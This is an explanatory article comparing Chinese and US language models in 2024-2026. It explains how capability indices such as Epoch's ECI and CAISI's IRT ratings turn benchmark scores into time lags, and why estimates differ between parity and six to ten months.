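# How far Chinese AI models trailed US models in 2024 and 2025, and whether their reasoning models caught up

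## What is being compared when Chinese and US models are ranked?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, are trained on huge amounts of text and can write answers, computer code and mathematics. Nearly all the strongest ones come from the United States or China. The main US developers in 2024 and 2025 were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The main Chinese developers, with their model families in parentheses where the names differ, were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (GLM), and the e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen). Analysts have disagreed for years about how the two groups compare. Some put the best Chinese models six to twelve months behind the best US ones, while others describe the two countries as level.

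In this debate, "frontier" means the best publicly released models at a given date, either worldwide or in one country. It excludes models that a company has finished but not released.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and most leading US models are not. A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold much of what the model has learned. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that the developer of an open-weight model posts these numbers publicly, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it, while US companies generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers and sell access. (An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, since its developer may disclose nothing about the training data.) Many Chinese companies started by building on Llama, the open-weight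 model from the US company Meta, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

Some Chinese models are closed, and some US models are open-weight. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offered only as a service in September 2025, and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published that August. So an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is not quite an estimate of how far China trails the US, although the two overlap heavily.

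### Reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out its working at length before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each question.

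The gains were large. On a hard high-school mathematics exam, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o got 9.3% of the questions right with one attempt at each, while o1-preview got 44.6% and the full o1 got 74.4%. The extra working also made o1 slower and more expensive. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) put it at nearly six times the cost of GPT-4o and 30 times slower.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits to results from many tests, the best model in the world before o1-preview was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 129.1, so it would have been about level with the world's best if it had been released two weeks earlier. But it came out on September 19, 2024, a week after o1-mini, which scores 136.6. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without the new training.

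Reasoning models were easier to match than they seemed, though. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described reasoning training as a second stage added to an ordinary model. He wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Any developer with a strong ordinary model could therefore build a good reasoning model, at least until the leaders began to spend hundreds of millions on the second stage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that several did so within months. The best known was DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released in January 2025, set off the argument about parity.

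### The tests

Most claims about who leads rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that testers give to every model. Seven benchmarks recur in the debate.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-question exam for the strongest US high-school students and a qualifier for the national Olympiad.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, an older collection of competition mathematics that OpenAI already considered too easy to separate the best models in September 2024.
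- GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, on which human experts score about 81%.
- SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, gives a model a real software project and a description of a fault, and the model has to write a working repair.
- FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred original mathematics problems, some of which would take a mathematician days.
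- ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a set of grid puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.
- Arena, formerly LMArena, has no answer key: people type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer.

Arena turns its votes into ratings like those of chess players. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the top US model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese model had 1,464. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the US model about 56% of the time. Stanford HAI also gives the lead as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage means very little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce it to about 1.6% without changing any predicted vote. Votes also measure which answers people like,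 and those answers are not always correct.

### Score gap, time lag and rate of progress

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three quantities. A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test on the same date, in percentage or rating points. A time lag is the number of months since the leading country's best model was only as good as the trailing country's best model is now. The rate of progress is how much a country's best score rises per year. On a scale without a ceiling, and with steady progress, they are linked:

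score gap = time lag × the leader's rate of progress

This link does not hold on a test with a ceiling. Suppose the best models in two invented countries, A and B, both improve by 12 points of ability a year, and B is always eight months behind, so its models are always eight points below A's. Both countries' models then take the same exam, which is hard for a model with an ability of 100 and easy for one at 125.

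| | A's ability | B's ability | A's exam score | B's exam score | Score gap on the exam | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 112 | 104 | 62% | 18% | 44 points | 8 months |
| One year later | 124 | 116 | 97% | 82% | 15 points | 8 months |
| Two years later | 136 | 128 | 100% | 99% | 1 point | 8 months |

After two years, B is still exactly as far behind A in time as it was at the start. But A's models have no questions left to get right, so anyone who followed only the exam would conclude that B had caught up.

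B can also seem to be falling back when its lag in months hasn't changed. If both countries doubled their pace and B stayed eight months behind, the gap in ability would grow from 8 points to 16. Something like this happened in early 2026. Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. At the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. But the frontier had been moving faster, from 150.3 in October 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, so each month of lag amounted to more points.

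A time lag also describes the past: it measures how long ago the leader was at the trailing country's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis, distinguishes this from how long the trailing country will need to reach the leader's present level, which is always a forecast. Both numbers are eight months in the invented example, but they differ as soon as B speeds up or slows down.

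The best-known evidence that Chinese models were catching up is a set of score gaps Stanford HAI measured between the two countries' top models at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024. The US lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It fell much less, from 13.5 to 8.1, on MMMU, which adds images to college-level questions. Stanford HAI counts MMLU and HumanEval among the tests that models have saturated, meaning that scores are now too high to tell the best models apart, so part of the narrowing comes from scores approaching the maximum.

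Epoch AI's scores, by contrast, show almost no change in the gap between the same two dates. At the end of 2023, the best US model on its list was GPT-4, at 126.2, and the best Chinese model was Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI, at 117.0. A year later, they were o1, at 142.7, and DeepSeek-V3, at 133.1. The gap was between nine and ten points both times, though most of these scores have error margins of several points. But saturation can't fully explain Stanford HAI's numbers. Among non-reasoning models, the best US model at the end of 2024 was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 135.2, only two points above DeepSeek-V3. Chinese developers had closed most of the gap in those models, and the overall US lead was almost entirely due to o1.

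### Release dates as a clock

Measuring a lag in months requires a date for each model, and nearly everyone uses the release date. It is the only date outsiders can check, but a company may choose to release a model well after building it.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it on April 16, 2025. A Chinese model that equaled o3 in August 2025 would have been eight months behind counting from the announcement, or four counting from the release. Anthropic's employees had access to the Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch on April 7, though scaling01 cautions that the early version may have differed from the one launched. Chinese models can have two dates as well. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights on July 27.

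If developers in both countries held their models back for equally long, the delays would cancel out, so only a difference in delays distorts the measured lag. Suppose US companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one. A lag of eight months between finished models would then appear as six months between releases. scaling01 thinks the real bias runs in this direction because US companies do more thorough safety testing, and suggests that the true lag could be about a month longer than the gap between releases. That is a guess, as companies rarely say when they finished a model.

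One of the few comparisons by training date comes from Amodei, who wrote that DeepSeek-V3 came close to US models "7-10 months older". He counted from the training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 to 12 months before January 2025, to DeepSeek's training run in November and December 2024. The two models were released six months apart, on June 20 and December 26, 2024. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so he is not a neutral source. Still, measuring by training date instead of release date adds one to four months to the gap, which is a lot when the dispute is over a gap of about six to twelve months.

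### Six to twelve months, or parity

The case that Chinese models lag rests mainly on measurements of time. According to Epoch AI, every model at the world frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that US companies and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of "six to 12 months", and declared that the lead was gone.

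The case for parity rests mainly on scores. Stanford HAI (2025) wrote that differences on major benchmarks had shrunk to "near parity in 2024". Its 2026 report called the performance gap "effectively closed", based on Arena ratings. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind the top US model, which under the Elo formula used in chess means that users would prefer the US model about 51% of the time.

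These positions contradict each other less than the headlines suggest, because a country can be eight months late and one point behind at the same time, as B was. They do conflict over the 2025 reasoning models. If the Chinese models reached top scores only on exams where US models were already near the maximum, they still lagged, and the scores matched because US models had little room to score higher. If they also matched US models released the same month on tests that left plenty of room for improvement, the lag had gone, at least for reasoning.

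## How is a lag in months calculated?

To measure a lag in months, analysts need a scale that has no ceiling and covers models released years apart. No single exam provides one, so they combine many benchmarks into one scale, place every model on it, and calculate the lag from it. Analysts can reasonably make different choices in doing this, which can change the answer by several months.

### Item response theory and CAISI's ratings

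The two scales most often used to compare Chinese and US models both treat the models as test-takers and draw on item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational and psychological testing. A student's percentage of correct answers depends on both the student's ability and the exam's difficulty. IRT separates the two by estimating every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty together, from all the right and wrong answers.

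CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It used a very simple form of IRT in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here, θ (theta) is a model's ability, δ (delta) is the difficulty of a task, and p is the probability that the model solves it. The S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted this formula by finding the values of θ and δ that best reproduced the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

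Under the formula, a model's odds of success on a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out when their odds are compared, so the abler model's odds are better by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability as a rating, like a chess player's. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds.

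In the DeepSeek evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The difference is 460 points:

ratio of the odds = 10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. The same factor has very different effects on easier and harder tasks:

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
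|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 10% | 61% | 51 points |
| Medium task | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Easy task | 90% | 99% | 9 points |

Each rating has a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true factor is probably between 11 and 18.

The factor of 14 applies to single tasks and shouldn't be expected for a whole benchmark. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 46%, an odds ratio of only 4.4. One reason is that some tasks in a benchmark are so easy or so hard that both models get nearly the same result on them, which reduces the overall difference.

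CAISI also sorted the benchmarks into five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and gave each domain equal weight, divided equally among its benchmarks. Of the nine benchmarks it listed for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three were mathematics exams and only ARC-AGI-2 tested abstract reasoning, so ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three exams combined. A different grouping would have produced different ratings from the same answers.

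### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve, but applies it to whole benchmarks. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α (alpha) describes how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep when the tasks are about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.

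Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% and 72%. A developer who raised a model's ECI from 140 to 150 could therefore report a gain of 20 or 47 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

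Epoch AI uses average scores because many benchmarks have no published question-by-question results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, points out a drawback of this method. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its questions would count about twice as much, even though they hadn't changed.

This method works even when models have not all taken the same tests. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, but that is enough as long as the tests overlap. Suppose an old model took tests 1 and 2, and a new one took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show how far apart they are, and the new model's results on tests 2 and 3 show how much harder test 3 is. Other models that took test 3 can then go on the same scale as the old one.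 Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes reveal little about its level.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, as the Celsius scale does with the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These two scores have no error margin by definition, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them. Unlike a percentage, an ECI has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point rise should in theory mean the same anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the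 length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long those tasks take people.

Both scales rely on methods designed for exams with many human candidates, and AI testing usually has far fewer test-takers and far more questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions based on six real benchmarks. Some standard estimation methods became impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could rank models unreliably when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. This is a reason for caution about CAISI's ratings, which are based on 35 models. CAISI's formula estimates only one number per task, which probably helps, but the ratings' margin of 28 points still depends on the formula being right.

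### Epoch AI's procedure, step by step

To turn scores into months, Epoch AI follows four steps:

1. For each country, it lists the models that had the highest ECI of any model from that country when they came out. It drops the earliest one on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese company Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B. Its data start in January 2023, and those two were probably not at the true frontier.
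2. For a given day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model released so far.
3. It finds the last time the best US model was no better than that, and counts the months since then. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.
4. It repeats this for every day, which gives an average, a minimum and a maximum.

On December 31, 2025, for example, the best Chinese model in the table that Epoch AI published with this analysis was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 145.3. With the one-point tolerance, a US model counts as no better if it scores up to 146.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the US lead in March 2025 with 144.0, is within that limit, but OpenAI's o3, released on April 16, 2025, is above it at 146.8. The US frontier was therefore last at the Chinese level on April 15, which gives a lag of about 8.5 months.

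The tolerance makes a large difference:

| Tolerance | US scores that count as no better | First better US model | Lag on December 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | up to 146.3 | o3 (146.8), April 16 | 8.5 months |
| 2 points | up to 147.3 | Grok 4 (147.4), July 9 | 5.7 months |
| 3 points | up to 148.3 | GPT-5 (150.0), August 7 | 4.8 months |

The frontier's long-run pace is 14 ECI points a year, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. But raising the tolerance from one point to two shortens the lag by almost three months, because the US record rises in jumps. The lag can start only on the release date of a US model, so a tiny change in a score can move the start by months.

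One or two points are also small compared with the uncertainty of the scores. Epoch AI gives o3 a confidence interval of 144.5 to 148.8 and Grok 4 one of 145.1 to 149.4. The interval for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2, which extends from about the level of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to slightly above that of GPT-5.2 in December. The Chinese figure does not depend on Qwen3-Max alone, because another Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, has nearly the same score, 145.26, and a narrower interval of 141.9 to 148.4. If Qwen3-235B-Thinking were the best Chinese model, the lag would be 9.2 months if its true score were at the bottom of that interval and 4.8 months if it were at the top. Neither figure includes the uncertainty of the US scores, so the real uncertainty is larger.

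New test results also change the lag calculated for a past date. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, and a later version of its table, which runs into the summer of 2026, has different scores for the same 2025 models. Qwen3-Max drops to 143.8, and the best Chinese model at the end of 2025 is now DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.5. With a one-point tolerance, o3 (147.1) now counts as equal, and the first better US model is o3-pro (147.51), which OpenAI released on June 10, 2025. The lag on December 31, 2025 becomes 6.7 months instead of 8.5. But o3-pro exceeds the tolerance by only 0.04 points. If it had been just under the limit, the lag would have been counted from GPT-5's release, making it 4.8 months.

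The measured lag also depends on the day chosen, because it grows by one day every day between Chinese releases. When Qwen3-235B-Thinking came out on July 25, 2025, o3 was a little over three months old. According to the earlier table, no Chinese model improved on Qwen3's score by more than 0.02 points for the rest of the year, so the lag had grown to 8.5 months by the end of the year. An average over many days, such as the seven months that Epoch AI reports, smooths out these rises and falls. Estimates made on the day of a big Chinese release will usually be among the shortest.

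### The nearest model or the distance between trend lines

Two models almost never have the same score, so a Chinese model usually falls between two US ones. scaling01 explains that counting from the weaker US model overstates the lag, while counting from the stronger one understates it. At the end of 2025, in Epoch AI's earlier table, the US models on either side were Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They came out three weeks apart, so the lag was 9.2 months counting from the weaker model and 8.5 counting from the stronger one.

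The difference can be much larger. In the same table, DeepSeek-R1, released on January 20, 2025, scored 139.3, which put it between o1-mini, from September 12, 2024, and o1, from December 17. Counting from o1-mini gives a lag of more than four months, and counting from o1 gives about one. Epoch AI describes counting from the date the US record rose above the Chinese model's score, which would mean counting from o1. But it also reports that the lag has never been less than four months, which fits counting from the weaker US model much better. Comparing published lags therefore requires knowing which count each one uses.

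The alternative is to draw a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it treats both countries alike, reflects the longer trend, and shows whether the gap is widening or closing. But the result depends on the type of curve, and a trend line hides sudden changes of pace.

The blogger applied both methods to Moonshot's Kimi K3, using a provisional ECI of 155.5 calculated from the first test results. That score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5. K3 came out on July 16, so its lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. The trend lines were 6.1 months apart. A trend line gives little weight to one unusually strong release, which is a mistake if the release is the start of faster progress rather than a fluke, and nobody can tell which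 it is on launch day. Epoch AI later put K3 at 157.3, still between the same two US models, so the range did not change.

CAISI offers both kinds of evidence for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines to each country's frontier models and concluded from the chart that the US frontier tends to lead by about eight months.

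A rough version of the trend-line method divides the score gap by the leader's rate of progress, without any curve fitting. Ho and colleagues reasoned this way about rival companies. The companies' ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the paper's own scale, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so Ho and colleagues concluded that the companies were probably only a few months apart.

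For the end of 2025, the same calculation gives a steadier result than Epoch AI's nearest-model method. In the earlier table, the best US model was Gemini 3 Pro, at 154.0, which is 8.7 points above Qwen3-Max. In the later one, it was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1, which is 8.6 points above DeepSeek-V3.2. At 14 points a year, those gaps amount to 7.5 and 7.4 months. The revision of the scores shortened the nearest-model lag by almost two months but barely changed this one. However, this calculation assumes that the frontier moved at its average pace during those months. When the frontier speeds up or slows down, the nearest-model method is more accurate.

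### Looking forward instead of back

All these figures are backward-looking, since they describe the past. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of the time China will need to reach the present US level. If both countries progress steadily, it comes from the same score gap, divided by the follower's rate of progress instead of the leader's:

forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ the follower's rate of progress

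For example, if the leader gains 14 points a year, a gap of eight points is a backward-looking lag of about seven months. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, it will need almost ten months to reach the leader's present level, and if it gains 20, it will need less than five. Even then it will still be behind, because the leader will also have improved.

scaling01 made such a forecast for Mythos Preview, the strongest US model in the comparison. Epoch AI had no score for it, so the blogger converted results from Anthropic's own version of the index and arrived at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, which is 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch on April 7, 2026. The uncertainty of the trend alone puts the date anywhere from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's own trend line gets there sooner, on December 23, 2026.

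The number of months also depends on when the count starts. scaling01 counts 11 months from the launch of Mythos Preview, but more than three of them had passed when K3 came out in July 2026, so the forecast wait from that day was less than eight months. The 11 months measure how long a US advantage is forecast to last after a launch, but anyone planning from the present needs the shorter figure.

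### Can one number stand for ability?

Both scales assume that a single number describes how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues write that this is plainly not true, and that they made the assumption for simplicity.

They tested it by predicting each model's score on each benchmark from its overall capability and comparing that with the real score. On average, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These errors suggest that Anthropic concentrated on code and Google on images.

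Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a technique that looks for the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences among models. One combination, in which every benchmark counts positively, accounted for about half of the variation. A second was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, which is where the "Claudiness" in the title comes from.

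The analysis offers two explanations for the strong common factor. One underlying ability may lift every score, or the skills may be separate and developers may improve all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores look much the same either way, but the explanation affects whether a measured lag extends to untested skills. If there is one underlying ability, a model that is seven months behind on the tested skills should be about seven months behind on others. If developers have to train each skill separately, a Chinese company could catch up on the skills that benchmarks cover and remain far behind on the rest. The author considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for separate skills.

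CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro allow a more direct check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 999, 199 points higher than DeepSeek's. By CAISI's formula, its odds should be about three times as good on every task, so apart from chance, it should come out ahead on every benchmark. CAISI reported these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
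| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 95% | 96% |
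| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was ahead on four of the nine tests, including all three mathematics exams. Each of those leads is small enough to be luck. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so a lead of five percentage points is one or two answers. But a model with three times the odds of success should rarely trail on four tests out of nine, and the results also split by subject, with DeepSeek's deficit almost entirely in puzzles, software and security. Its rating of 800 averages near-parity in mathematics and science with a clear lag elsewhere.

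The same model can therefore have different lags in different domains. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On cybersecurity tasks, its closest match was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cybersecurity.

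## How far behind were Chinese models in 2024 and 2025, and was the gap closing?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models of 2024 and 2025 six to ten months behind the best US ones. The gap narrowed sharply at times but was nearly as wide at the end of 2025 as at the start of 2024. On the ECI, the US led by 9.2 points at the end of 2023, 9.6 at the end of 2024 and 8.6 at the end of 2025. In between, the lead fell to about three points several times, including in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

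### The estimates

Epoch AI and CAISI compare the best Chinese models with the best US ones. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, as has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that has tested frontier models since late 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives general estimates, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives estimates for cybersecurity.

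| Source | Comparison | Test | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | Chinese and US models | 16 benchmarks | Up to April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models | Cybersecurity tasks | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models | Long tasks, mostly in software | Up to the third quarter of 2025 | At most 8 months |
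| AISI | Open and closed models | Eight benchmarks | Up to the third quarter of 2025 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and all models | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

The longest lag Epoch AI found, 14 months, is the time Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and no Chinese model on the index matched it until DeepSeek-V2, on May 7, 2024. DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.3 points below GPT-4 and counted as a match only because Epoch AI treats a model within one point as equal. In the later version of the scores, it is 1.6 points below, and the first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month after DeepSeek-V2.

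DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4 but was still only three points below the best model in the world, because the best US models had barely improved in that time. According to Epoch AI, the top US score rose from 126.2 to 127.6 between March 2023 and April 2024.

A lag in months is also very sensitive to small differences in scores when the top score is barely rising. In June 2024, Qwen2-72B scored 125.3, within a point of GPT-4, which was almost 15 months old, and 1.2 points below Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was just over three months old. The two US models are only 0.3 points apart, yet Qwen2-72B was three or 15 months behind depending on which one it is compared with.

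AISI's cybersecurity figure comes from a narrower test of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, which it uses to compare models over time. The easiest tasks require some technical background, and the eight hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years of experience. Internal testing showed a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. Most of the leading open models were Chinese, but AISI doesn't name the ones it tested in 2025, so the figure is not strictly a measure of China's lag. The same kind of test showed a shorter lag in 2026.

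AISI based its two general estimates on other organizations' results. The shorter estimate uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index combines eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming, languages and reasoning. The longer estimate uses results from METR, a nonprofit that rates tasks by how long they take a person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In both cases, AISI counted the months until an open model matched each leading closed model.

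This method is biased toward short lags because it counts only the closed models that open models have already matched. If open developers matched one model after four months and were still working on another after nine, the average would include only the four-month lag. AISI's charts mark the closed models that no open model had matched, but these have no measured lag to include in the average.

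AISI suggests two possible reasons why the same models were four months behind on one test and up to eight on the other. Developers behind the frontier may have optimized more for well-known benchmarks, or open models may have had more trouble with long tasks. In either case, a short lag on popular benchmarks is weak evidence of how a model will handle long tasks.

METR's results for individual models, which Epoch AI collected, also show a long lag. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B could complete tasks of about five minutes, while o1-preview, released a week earlier, could complete tasks of 22 minutes. By November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking could complete tasks of 54 minutes. That was between o1 (39 minutes) and o3 (91 minutes), or roughly seven to 11 months behind the US frontier. But the interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 25 to 98 minutes, so the model might have been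 as good as o3.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in the same month and found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but still behind the leading US models. In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3 was close to US models seven to ten months older. That gap is within the same range, although he counted from training rather than release.

The estimates agree fairly well when grouped by method. Comparisons that cover many kinds of work, or that use private or long tasks, mostly give lags of six to ten months. The estimates of three or four months all come from comparing open-weight models with closed ones.

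### Why are the lags of open-weight models shorter?

Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at three or four months and the Chinese lag at seven, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The two estimates differ mainly because of how Epoch AI treats ties.

In the comparison between China and the US, a Chinese model counts as having caught up if it scores within one point of a US model. In the comparison of open and closed models for early 2026, Epoch AI instead tested whether a closed model was significantly better. It recalculated the index many times, each time from a random resampling of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Since most scores are uncertain by several points, an open model can meet this standard even if its best estimate is well below the closed model's.

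Epoch AI reports that open models' lag would have been six months instead of four if a model had needed a strictly higher score to count as having caught up. Six months is close to the average lag of seven months for Chinese models, although the two figures cover different periods.

The earlier estimate was also shorter because it included US open-weight models. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B on July 23, 2024. In the data from October 2025, it scored 128.1, against 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI counted them as equal. Open-weight models were therefore level with the frontier for seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Chinese models were behind, because the best one at the time, Qwen2-72B, scored 125.5. Including US models affects the estimate mainly for 2024, because Chinese developers made most of the best open-weight models in 2025.

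The two studies also average the lag differently. The study of Chinese models averages it over days, so a long wait like the one for GPT-4 counts on every day it lasts. In its October 2025 study of open-weight models, Epoch AI averaged the lag over levels of capability instead. It drew one line for open models and one for closed models, then measured the time between the lines at every score both groups had reached, so scores that only closed models had reached didn't count.

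Measured this way, open-weight models were 3.5 months behind on average, with a wide 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also found an average gap of seven points, with an interval of zero to 14. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, seven points would be six months, which again is much closer to the Chinese figure.

Scores for new models were particularly uncertain because few benchmark results existed for them. In October 2025, Epoch AI gave Kimi K2, which Moonshot had released in July, a score of 134.8, and a few months later it raised the score to 140.4. That 5.6-point increase equals almost five months of progress at the frontier, so a revision to one model's score could be as large as the whole open-weight lag.

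### How much of the narrowing was a ceiling effect?

Stanford HAI's benchmark results are the main evidence that China was catching up quickly in 2024. US leads on its four tests shrank by 40% to 98% within a year. Leads can shrink this much as scores approach a test's maximum, even if the difference in ability stays the same. We can calculate the size of this effect with the ECI formula.

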